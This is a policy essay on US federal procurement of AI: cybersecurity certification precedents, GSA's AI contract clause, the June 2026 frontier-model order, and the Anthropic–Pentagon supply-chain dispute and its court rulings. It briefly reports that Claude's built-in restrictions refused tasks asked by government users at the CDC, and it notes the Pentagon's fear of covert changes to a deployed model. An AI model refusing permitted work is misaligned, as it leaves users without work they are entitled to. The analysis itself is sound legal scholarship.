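### Defence contractors' computer networks

Defence contractors hold a lot of sensitive but unclassified information, such as drawings of aircraft parts. The Pentagon began to require protection for some of it in 2013, and gave contractors until the end of 2017 to adopt 110 security controls written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Contractors only had to declare that they complied. Flow-down clauses extended the duty to subcontractors that handled the same information.

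Attestation proved unreliable when it was first seriously tested. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) describes a 2019 audit of nine contractors that found they were not meeting many of the controls, including some of the most basic. The Pentagon responded by rating its confidence in suppliers' claims. The rating was low for a self-assessment, medium if officials read the supplier's security plan and interviewed its staff, and high only if they inspected the site.

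The Pentagon also proposed a much stricter scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which would require suppliers to get a certificate before they could win a contract. Suppliers and some agencies objected to the paperwork and the reliance on private auditors. The Pentagon then cut the number of suppliers that would need an outside audit from 221,286 to 78,085, keeping the requirement for those with the more sensitive information. Schoemaker reports that an outside assessment and certificate would cost an estimated $37,000 or so a year, compared with $14,300 for a self-assessment. The extra $22,700 matters little to Boeing but could deter a machine shop with a few federal orders from doing defence work.

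The revised scheme reached contracts in November 2025, at first mostly through self-assessments. The Pentagon planned to make outside assessments routine a year later. On that schedule, independent checks would replace suppliers' own assurances for the riskier contracts about seven years after the audit and nine years after the original deadline. It is too early to know whether the checks reduce theft of defence information.

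Schoemaker says that companies often carry government security practices into their commercial business, and that the federal framework has become a de facto standard worldwide. The framework has spread, but companies had good reasons of their own to adopt a free, well-known guide to preventing break-ins. CMMC gives contractors less reason to change all their systems, since they can keep the Pentagon's information on a separate, well-protected part of their network and certify only that part.

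CMMC has survived two changes of president. The first Trump administration announced it, the Biden administration narrowed it and wrote it into regulations, and the second Trump administration put it into contracts. Both parties worried about foreign spies stealing military designs.

A similar rule for ordinary software did not last. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, which supplied network software to many federal agencies. In September 2022 OMB told agencies to use only software whose producers attested that they followed secure development practices. Producers could sign a government form or provide an outside assessment instead. Agencies began collecting the forms in 2024. In January 2026 OMB withdrew the requirement, calling it unproven and burdensome, and left each agency to decide what evidence to ask for. Few agencies had much time to learn whether the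 forms were accurate or made software safer.

### Which rules spread, and which lasted

The legal form of a rule and the ease of confining it to government work explain much of the difference between these cases.

| Rule | Could a supplier confine the change? | Did it reach other customers? | Legal form | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car safety equipment | Only at high cost | Yes, with a mandate close behind | Statute | In force, but largely superseded |
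| Energy Star computers | Yes, but with little benefit | Probably | Order, then statute | In force |
| Section 508 | Only by keeping two versions | Probably | Statute | In force |
| Equal employment order | Generally no | Within contractors' own workforces | Executive order | Revoked in 2025 |
| CMMC | Yes, with a separate network | Little evidence | Regulation | In force |
| Software attestation | In principle | No good evidence | OMB memo | Withdrawn in 2026 |

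Government requirements for cars, computers and office software spread to other buyers because manufacturers put the change into a design that all their customers shared. The government did not need to be strict, as the 7% compliance rate for energy-efficient purchasing shows. Security rules for networks spread less because a supplier can build a separate network for the government, as many cloud companies did for FedRAMP. The equal employment order avoided that problem by covering the contractor's whole company. An agency buying AI could do the same by requiring a developer to test every frontier model it trains, including those it never sells to the government. The developer would then have to decide whether government sales were worth changing all its work.

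The equal employment order and the software attestation rested on presidential power alone, so a president could end either without asking Congress. The order lasted for decades, and large employers had grown used to it. The attestation lasted little more than three years, and software companies had barely begun to comply. Statutes have protected the other rules even when an administration was hostile, as with Energy Star. CMMC's regulations fall in between. An administration can repeal them, but it normally has to propose the change publicly and consider objections, including those from companies that have already paid for their certificates.

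## What do governments require of the AI companies they buy from?

US federal terms for buying AI come from White House orders, budget-office memos and agencies' own clauses. Since October 2026 they have also included a standard clause from GSA, whose contracts other agencies use to order software. Most of these terms protect the government's data or its ability to use what it buys. Almost none deal with dangerous capabilities, such as help with hacking or biological weapons, or with loss of control over an AI system.

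### From White House memos to contract clauses

In April 2025 OMB sent agencies two memos on AI. M-25-21, on how agencies use AI, requires them to test a system and assess its likely effects before relying on it for a decision with serious consequences for people, such as whether someone receives a benefit. M-25-22, on how agencies buy AI, directs them to favour American products, avoid depending on one vendor, and stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission. Both memos bind agencies, which then have to write terms for their suppliers. The law firm Bradley (2026) interprets M-25-22 as directing every agency to adopt requirements like those in GSA's clause.

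President Trump's July 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" added a political condition. Agencies may buy only language models that follow its "unbiased AI principles" of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. In December 2025 OMB told agencies to collect documents and disclosures from AI vendors and to revise their purchasing policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

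The Energy Department turned the principles into a contract term. Tillipman reports that its contracting officers, the officials who sign and manage contracts, must insert a clause into the AI contracts it covers, and that a supplier that breaks it may lose the contract. The clause also applies to subcontractors at every tier, so in the letter-sorting example it could bind the frontier developer whether or not the letters passed through the developer's servers. But it requires only that the model be truthful and neutral. A False Claims Act case would be hard to win, because prosecutors would have to prove that a vendor's claim of neutrality was false.

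### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA's clause has the number GSAR 552.239-7001, after the agency's own purchasing regulation. GSA published a draft on 6 March 2026 and another on 17 June, then adopted a final text that became mandatory for new GSA contracts on 19 October. The scope changed each time, and so did the duties of the companies involved:

| Term | March draft | June draft | October text |
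|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | Any "AI capabilities" | Language models that process government data, unless incidental or part of a common product | Products in which a language model is a material feature, including document tools |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | US-controlled models preferred, with minor foreign components allowed | Foreign-control terms remain, but contractors need not pass them down for fully open models or open-source components |
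| Companies bound besides the main contractor | Every "service provider" | Companies in four defined roles, each with its own clause | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Main contractor's duty to check them | Answers for their compliance | Due diligence | Best efforts at due diligence |

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), asked for an irrevocable licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The draft barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but did not require the vendor to retrain its model. A developer could presumably have kept refusals that the model had learned in training, but not a separate filter that enforced its usage policy. The draft made no exception for filters that block help with weapons. An agency and its vendor could negotiate a different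 licence for a particular order, but not different terms on testing or unbiased AI.

GSA published that draft three days after the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over usage limits. By June GSA had dropped both the broad licence and the ban on refusals, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The new licence covered only the work described in the contract or order, and only features that the vendor already sold commercially. Neither Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) nor the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that the October changes restored either term.

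In March the clause also overrode any conflicting terms of the contractor or its service providers, including providers that had no contract with the government. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would be responsible for its AI provider's compliance with every provision, although its only agreement with that provider is a click-through contract it cannot negotiate.

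The October text still overrides conflicting terms of service and click-through agreements. But it overrides a usage policy only where the policy contradicts the clause, so the override has much less effect without the broad licence. For example, a vendor's ban on using its model for mass surveillance would probably still apply in a contract for sorting letters.

The March ban on foreign AI extended to every component, which would have excluded foreign open-source software used inside American products. The June draft told contractors to "maximize" the use of models from US-incorporated companies free of foreign control, but allowed incidental foreign components if they created no security risk. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) reports that GSA asked commenters whether the clause dealt with foreign owners who could covertly change a model without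 any change in the company that held the contract.

In October GSA eased the rules for passing these terms to subcontractors, with an exception for "fully open" models whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and data. Models with only published weights do not qualify. Developers of well-known "open" models usually keep their training data private, so few of those models will qualify.

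The June flow-down rules would have explicitly covered frontier developers, because one of the four roles was "LLM Developer", a company that designs, trains or makes available the underlying model. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the requirements would reach developers with no part in the main contract.

The October text has no such roles. It binds a subcontractor only if that company handles government data, a change Nvidia had asked for. If the letter-sorting product sends each letter to the developer's own servers, the developer is covered. If a cloud company runs the model and the developer never receives the letters, the cloud company is covered and the developer probably is not. Health-privacy law has the same gap. Basing coverage on who handles the data makes sense for protecting letters, but it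 would not work for a safety condition, because how a developer tests its model for dangerous abilities has nothing to do with who stores the letters.

### What the final text requires

GSA adopted the clause through memo RGO-2026-01, which Jeffrey Koses, its senior procurement executive, first issued in January 2026 to simplify the agency's regulations. The memo approves *class deviations*, which are departures from the published regulation that apply to a whole class of contracts. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) lets contracting officers use a deviation immediately, requires them to use it from its effective date, and lets them decide whether to add it to existing contracts.

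GSA added the AI clause on 28 September and planned to put it into its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts on 6 November. The deviation that added it lasts until GSA withdraws it or, after public comment, turns it into a regulation. For now, the clause is about as vulnerable to a change of policy as OMB's software attestation rule, which lasted little more than three years.

The clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an AI agent, a document tool with a language model or a similar product, and government data goes into or comes out of the model. It does not cover AI that a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. A consulting firm could therefore use a model that the clause does not govern to draft a report for an agency. The clause also excludes AI without a language model, such as most face-recognition software.

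A contractor must report a material change to a model within seven calendar days if the change weakens the model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, materially increases bias, or makes its answers worse or less truthful. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the company evaluated it and any harm the company found.

*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) points out that the seven-day notice period starts when the company identifies the problem. If a developer updates a model on 1 November and realises on 20 November that users can now trick it into giving dangerous advice, the notice is due on 27 November. By then, agencies have had the vulnerable model for 26 days. A company that does not look for such problems may never have to send a notice.

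The notice also covers only weaker safeguards. If a new model is much better at hacking but its guardrails are as strong as before, the contractor has nothing to report. The agency may still learn about the improvement, because contractors must use reasonable efforts to offer access to a successor model before withdrawing the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. This is a light requirement for Anthropic, which gave customers 61 days' notice before retiring one of its models on 30 November. If another company controls the model, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access to the replacement.

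A contractor must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. In March the 72-hour limit applied to security incidents, and the June draft also covered any known failure to comply. The notice can reveal a breach that the agency would not notice itself, such as a subcontractor training a model on the agency's data, but only if the contractor discovers the breach and admits it.

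The government may run its own automated tests on the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of its choosing. It tests the product as its users receive it, and the contractor must make best efforts to supply the tools. Under the March draft, the government did not have to show vendors its test questions, which would have made it hard for them to prepare for a known test, as eClinicalWorks did.

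This right is the strongest check in the clause, but no agency has to use it. Few agencies could write a good test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, so GSA would need specialists such as the Commerce Department's CAISI. Testing the finished product shows only how well its safeguards hold. To find out what a model could do if someone stole it or got around the safeguards, testers usually need a version without safeguards, and the clause does not give the government a right to one.

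The government may suspend use of a model at any time. If it ends a contract because the supplier broke the terms, the supplier may have to pay the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. When a contract ends, the supplier must delete government data and any custom models, and document the deletion in writing. The March draft required it to "certify" deletion. Koses's memo says that GSA's regulations cannot require certifications from contractors unless a statute allows it, which may explain the change.

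For AI agents, the contractor must provide a summary of recorded actions, including the sources an agent consulted and any human access to the data. The clause states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". If the system cannot yet produce one, the contractor may promise to use its best efforts to develop the feature.

The unbiased-AI terms shrank the most. The October text drops the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and asks contractors to use reasonable efforts to make models accurate, objective and open about uncertainty. Tillipman's reaction to the change gave *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) its title. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will that officials could still use the right to test for ideological content to exclude a vendor whose answers they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy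 & Technology thought the shorter version reduced the room for political use but did not remove it.

### The June order and Memorandum 11

The June 2026 executive order on frontier models is the most direct federal attempt to examine dangerous capabilities, but participation is voluntary. A developer may ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials compare the model with a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other security and cybersecurity officials. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and their early access is meant to improve the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

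The order does not authorise compulsory licences for developing or releasing a model. It gives developers no right to see the government's assessment and no way to challenge the NSA director's decision under the order. Tillipman argues that nothing in the order stops the director from designating a model without a request from its developer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days of access, but the White House cut this to 30 after technology leaders objected. OpenAI said within days that it would take part.

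A covered designation is a warning that a model is unusually capable, and Tillipman cautions against reading it as a seal of approval. It can still help a developer sell, because the order requires the government's cybersecurity agency to help federal, state and local bodies and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued within days of the order, directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies. This includes contracts in which the company is only a subcontractor, so an integrator could lose work because of the conduct of the developer whose model it uses. That gives integrators a reason to avoid developers in dispute with the government. The memorandum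 applies to conduct across a company's business, so it reaches further than a clause that covers one product.

### Have the voluntary terms become requirements?

Tillipman describes three ways the voluntary review of frontier models could become a requirement in practice: a statute, formal rules from the executive branch, and terms in individual contracts. Events since June support some parts of this forecast more than others.

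A statute would be the clearest way to put safety conditions on government purchases of AI, and the requirement that agencies buy accessible technology shows that this can work. Congress could bar agencies from buying a frontier model that has not been through an approved review. The draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June would instead impose requirements directly on large developers, whether or not they sell to the government. If it became law, a purchasing statute would be less necessary.

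The executive branch has shown that it can turn an order into contract terms, but the process was slow and weakened the requirement. GSA's clause took effect almost 15 months after the unbiased-AI order, and by then it required only "reasonable efforts". The June order is not as far along. Its benchmark and voluntary framework were due by 1 August, but the accounts of GSA's October clause mention no duty to take part in the review.

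Individual contracts are the hardest to track, because a contracting officer can give a company credit for taking part in the review without announcing a policy. An officer may also consider participation when deciding whether a company is "responsible" enough to receive a contract, but GSA's rules limit this. Officers must tell a rejected company why they found it not responsible, and they would struggle to give a useful reason if they had relied on a classified benchmark. They should also avoid rejecting a company repeatedly on the same information about past performance, since that could amount to an unofficial ban.

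The clearest case of voluntary access becoming compulsory in practice came through export controls, not purchasing. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models after the company agreed to pre-release access, among other things. This was a quicker way for the government to get access than any contract. The government's threats as a buyer have also become more credible since a federal appeals court backed the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the department.

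### What the terms protect

Some terms serve more than one purpose, but each has a main beneficiary:

| Term | Where it appears | Mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training models with agency data | M-25-22, GSA drafts | Government data |
| Deletion of data and custom models | GSA clause | Government data |
| Flow-down to companies that handle the data | GSA clause | Government data |
| Limits on foreign control | GSA clause | Government data |
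| 72-hour notice of violations | GSA clause | Government data |
| Priority over the vendor's terms | GSA clause | Government's freedom of use |
| Time to try a successor model | GSA clause | Government's freedom of use |
| Right to suspend use | GSA clause | Government's freedom of use |
| Ending contracts over conduct that conflicts with AI policy | Memorandum 11 | Government's freedom of use |
| Truthful or accurate answers | Unbiased-AI order, Energy Department and GSA clauses | The public |
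| Seven-day notice of weakened safeguards | GSA clause | The public |
| Government testing | GSA clause | The public |
| Summaries of AI agents' actions | GSA clause | The public |

None of the 13 terms requires a developer to test for dangerous capabilities or to show that it can keep control of its models, but two could help with those risks. Officials could choose to cover them in government testing, and the seven-day notice would reveal a weakened safeguard, such as one that stops a model from helping with malware. The four terms I listed under "the public" also protect agencies as customers, since agencies want accurate answers for their own work.

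This pattern follows from how purchasing works. A contracting officer is responsible for the agency's letters and budget, and can easily justify requiring suppliers to protect them. The officer would find it harder to justify paying more for a letter-sorting tool on the grounds that its developer takes better care of an unreleased model.

### Should safety testing be a condition of sale?

GSA could amend its clause to bar agencies from buying a frontier model unless an independent tester has examined it for dangerous capabilities. It could start by requiring proof of the outside audits that six companies promised in the White House accord. GSA added the clause to the memo the day before the companies signed the accord, so it could not have built on those promises.

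The cost of a review would depend on whether it delayed releases. If a review delayed each major release by 30 days, Anthropic might lose 5% of one month's sales each time, a guess for illustration. The company's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month, so each delay would cost $280 million in sales and, at a 50% margin, $140 million in profit. With two delays a year, the lost profit would exceed the $250 million that Anthropic might have expected to earn from all its public-sector customers, and on financial grounds it should leave the federal market. A review that ran alongside the company's own final tests might cause no delay and cost very little.

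Even an inexpensive review is open to objections. Tillipman warns that one office with early access to every frontier model would attract spies and could become too close to the companies. Her plan for accredited outside testers would avoid concentrating access in one office, but the testers would still need money and skilled staff. Developers might also choose the most lenient tester, as critics say cloud companies can do under FedRAMP.

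Officials could also use a minimum safety requirement for political ends. The order on "woke" AI shows how quickly a president can attach a contested political standard to federal purchases, and a vague requirement that models be "safe" would make it easy to do the same. Officials would have less room to do this if the requirement were that a named laboratory had tested the model for particular abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen. That requirement would still miss models that a developer uses internally and never sells, unless it covered the whole company, as the equal employment order did.

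### States, cities and the EU

American states and cities buy less AI than the federal government, and their terms tend to focus on disclosure. California's 2024 guidelines on buying generative AI tell bidders to disclose any generative AI in what they offer, and tell agencies to assess its risks before signing a contract. San José helped to found the GovAI Coalition, a group of public bodies that shares template contract terms and a standard fact sheet for AI vendors to complete. Shared forms reduce the work of answering many small buyers and make it harder for vendors to ignore those buyers.

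Some state and local governments may also end up with federal terms. They can buy information technology through GSA's catalogue, and the March draft defined "Government" to include any body authorised to use GSA's purchasing services.

The EU's model clauses are more demanding on paper, but public buyers don't have to use them. A community of public buyers supported by the European Commission published an updated set in March 2025, building on clauses that the city of Amsterdam had written for its own contracts. One version covers high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who receives a benefit, and a lighter version covers other AI. Under the high-risk version, the supplier promises the buyer much of what the AI Act requires, including managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, governing data properly, keeping records and allowing human oversight.

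The European clauses cover the people affected by a decision more fully than GSA's clause, which is mostly about the agency and its data. Federal policy leaves the agency to protect the person whose benefit is at stake. The two sets of terms are closer on frontier risks, since neither requires tests of biological or cyber capabilities. European buyers have less need for such a requirement because the AI Act already requires providers of the most advanced models to address those risks, and the AI Office can fine them. An American agency that wants the same assurance has to negotiate for it or rely on the developer's voluntary promises.

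## What happens when a developer refuses the government's terms?

A supplier that rejects a buyer's terms normally loses only the sale. In early 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using its model, Claude, and the government tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and defence contractor. Anthropic sued, and two courts reached opposite conclusions about whether the government had acted lawfully.

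### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in its August 2026 order, and the two sides disputed little of it.

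Anthropic's terms for military users were already looser than its commercial terms. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human making the decision. These two limits were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It cannot see what the military asks Claude Gov, the version for national security users, and it cannot change the model or switch it off once the military has it. Anthropic would probably have learned of a breach only if someone reported it.

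In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake would do. That is a claim about the product's limits, like an aircraft maker's maximum speed. On surveillance, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a promise to use Claude only lawfully gives the public little protection against them.

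### From the ultimatum to the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying the company could not agree "in good conscience". He had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it.

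Civilian agencies that had no part in the dispute over weapons complied at once. GSA removed Claude from its AI platform the same day. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to use a Claude model, and State Department staff were told to remove Anthropic as a subcontractor.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, set out the formal justification in a four-page risk assessment dated Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's announcement. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer then told the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

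After the ban, Anthropic stood to lose many times the value of its Pentagon contracts by refusing, because the government had also threatened its other business. In the model of the supplier's choice, the government had raised S, the sales at stake, without buying anything more.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws that let the Pentagon exclude a supplier without the usual procedure for barring a contractor. Anthropic had to sue in two courts because challenges under the newer law go only to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

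| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Purchases covered | National security systems | Information technology more generally |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

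In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, which covers the danger of an adversary trying to "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. Lin read the definition as aimed at hidden attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly.

Lin also found that the evidence did not support the Pentagon's fears. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that a deployed model does not change, that Anthropic cannot access it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it. Lin replied that many other suppliers of defence software could do the same.

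The Pentagon also skipped procedural safeguards. Section 3252 requires the secretary to tell Congress which less drastic measures he considered and why they would not work, but Hegseth named none in his letters. The department's rules require a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who ran a different office, provided it. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued, and Lin found that this violated its right to due process.

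Lin's central finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. To win such a claim, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same regardless of the speech. Lin relied on officials' words as evidence of the motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael's memo said the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". When Lin asked the government's lawyer whether the government could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, he would not answer yes or no.

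Under the ruling, the Pentagon can choose another supplier, but the government cannot punish Anthropic by excluding it from all federal work and telling defence contractors to drop it.

The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges weighing a contained financial risk to one company against judicial management of how the military buys AI during a conflict. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

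Section 4713 covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use. Anthropic argued that the whole list describes hostile acts, but the majority disagreed. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical article by CCIA, an industry group that backed Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow. Neither meaning requires bad intentions, so the question is "what Anthropic does, not why". On this reading, Anthropic manipulated Claude so as to deny its use when it built the model to decline certain tasks.

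The majority also relied on past events. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users asked for, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two sides had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation.

The California record makes this evidence look weaker. The refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the overseas operation.

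Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that Congress wrote the 2018 law to stop "nefarious actors" from committing "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that, under the majority's definition, a contractor is a risk if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

Both readings have support in the text. Congress put the word "maliciously" in front of only one item in the list, which suggests that the others do not all require malice. But the majority's definitions are so broad that they cover a software company that switches off a product when the licence expires, since it controls the product so as to deny its use. Congress can hardly have meant to call that a supply-chain risk. Henderson's reading avoids this result, so I find it more persuasive.

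### Did Anthropic lose its contracts for speaking or for refusing?

The two rulings on the meaning of "supply-chain risk" are compatible because they interpret different statutes. The rulings on speech are harder to reconcile because they apply the same constitutional protection to the same events. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

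The central disagreement is whether the Pentagon would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that a deal was "very close", which can support either answer. Lin thought nobody would write that to a company he really considered a saboteur. But if the restriction itself was the risk, as the D.C. Circuit majority held, a deal removing the restriction would also have removed the risk, so it made sense to keep negotiating.

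A government filing in California weakens that defence. In it, the government said the Pentagon feared secret changes to the model regardless of its contractual rights, which implies that accepting the term would not have removed the danger. The majority's account also does not explain why civilian agencies had to stop using Claude, since their work had nothing to do with the Pentagon's contract. The two posts of 27 February read to me more like punishment than a change of supplier, even if the Pentagon also had a real objection to the restrictions.

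On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, before the full court had announced a decision, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to the rehearing. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

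The government had also appealed Lin's earlier order suspending the ban. Both sides asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, to wait for the Washington appeals court to rule. If the two courts disagree about speech, the Supreme Court will have a strong reason to take the case.

Until a court rules otherwise, Claude remains barred from the Pentagon's information systems, including those that contractors run for it. Lin's ruling protects the rest of Anthropic's federal business.

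### Would the law allow a safety-testing condition?

Suppose a president who worries about AI risks uses the same buying power differently. An executive order tells agencies to buy a frontier model only if an independent laboratory tested it for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, before its public release. Older cases limit such a condition in four ways.

Presidents who set purchasing policy by executive order usually rely on the Procurement Act of 1949, which aims to give the government an economical and efficient purchasing system. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the D.C. Circuit upheld President Carter's order that larger contractors comply with his voluntary limits on wage and price increases. The court required a "sufficiently close nexus" between the order and economy or efficiency in purchasing. It found one because lower inflation would reduce what the government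 paid, even if some contracts cost more at first.

Courts were much less willing to accept President Biden's 2021 order that contractors' staff be vaccinated against Covid-19. Three federal appeals courts found that he had probably exceeded his powers. Broadly, they objected that a law about efficient purchasing does not let a president manage the health of millions of workers. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, but its judgment lost its legal force after Biden withdrew the order in 2023.

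Our testing order would survive a court challenge most easily where it protected agencies. A model that hackers can easily turn against its user is a bad purchase, and replacing it halfway through a contract is expensive. Biological weapons are a harder case, because the danger comes mainly from what some other customer might do with the model. A court following *Kahn* might accept that a pandemic would cost the government a great deal, but one following the vaccine cases would probably call the order public-safety regulation. Congress could avoid this problem by enacting the condition by statute, as it did for car safety equipment in 1964.

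The main precedent on contractors' speech is *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), about a rubbish collector in Kansas who lost his county contract after criticising the commissioners. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from this kind of retaliation, but that courts must weigh their speech against the government's interests as a buyer. Lin declined to apply that balancing test because a ban that reaches private business between other companies is not an ordinary contract decision. She added that Anthropic would have won under it anyway.

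In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down Congress's requirement that groups receiving money to fight HIV and AIDS adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The government may decide what its money pays for, but it may not use that money to control what recipients say outside the programme.

A testing condition should survive both cases, because it concerns a product and requires the seller to provide facts about it. The order could not also require a developer to declare that AI threatens humanity, or to stop criticising the test. An agency could reject a developer for refusing the test, but not for criticising it publicly after taking it. If a company both refused the test and criticised it, courts would face the same question about motive as in Anthropic's case. Officials could make that question easier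 to answer by publishing the condition in advance and applying it to every bidder.

Congress might instead give technology grants only to states that buy tested models. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to withhold 5% of certain highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. Such conditions must be clear, serve the general welfare, and relate to the purpose of the money. They must not coerce the states or violate any other part of the Constitution.

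In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) the Supreme Court found that Congress had coerced states by threatening to take away all their Medicaid money if they refused to expand the programme. That money made up more than 10% of an average state's budget, compared with less than half of 1% for the highway money at stake in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987).

A modest AI grant with a testing condition would easily pass legal review. A threat to withhold a state's Medicaid money unless its agencies bought only tested models would almost certainly fail, because it would be coercive and have little to do with health care for the poor. The rule against coercion protects states, so an AI developer could not use it to escape a condition on its own sales.

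In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin law that barred the state from buying from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law, because the state was using its purchases to punish conduct that Congress had already regulated. In the *Boston Harbor* case (1993), the court let a Massachusetts agency require a labour agreement on its own construction project, because the agency was acting as a private owner might.

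California could probably refuse today to buy untested models, because Congress has passed no general law on frontier safety testing that would conflict with the refusal. That could change if Congress passed the draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, which would override state frontier safety laws. A rule about the model California was buying would then resemble the condition the Supreme Court upheld in *Boston Harbor*. A rule excluding any company that had ever released an untested model would be much closer to the one the Court struck down in *Gould*.

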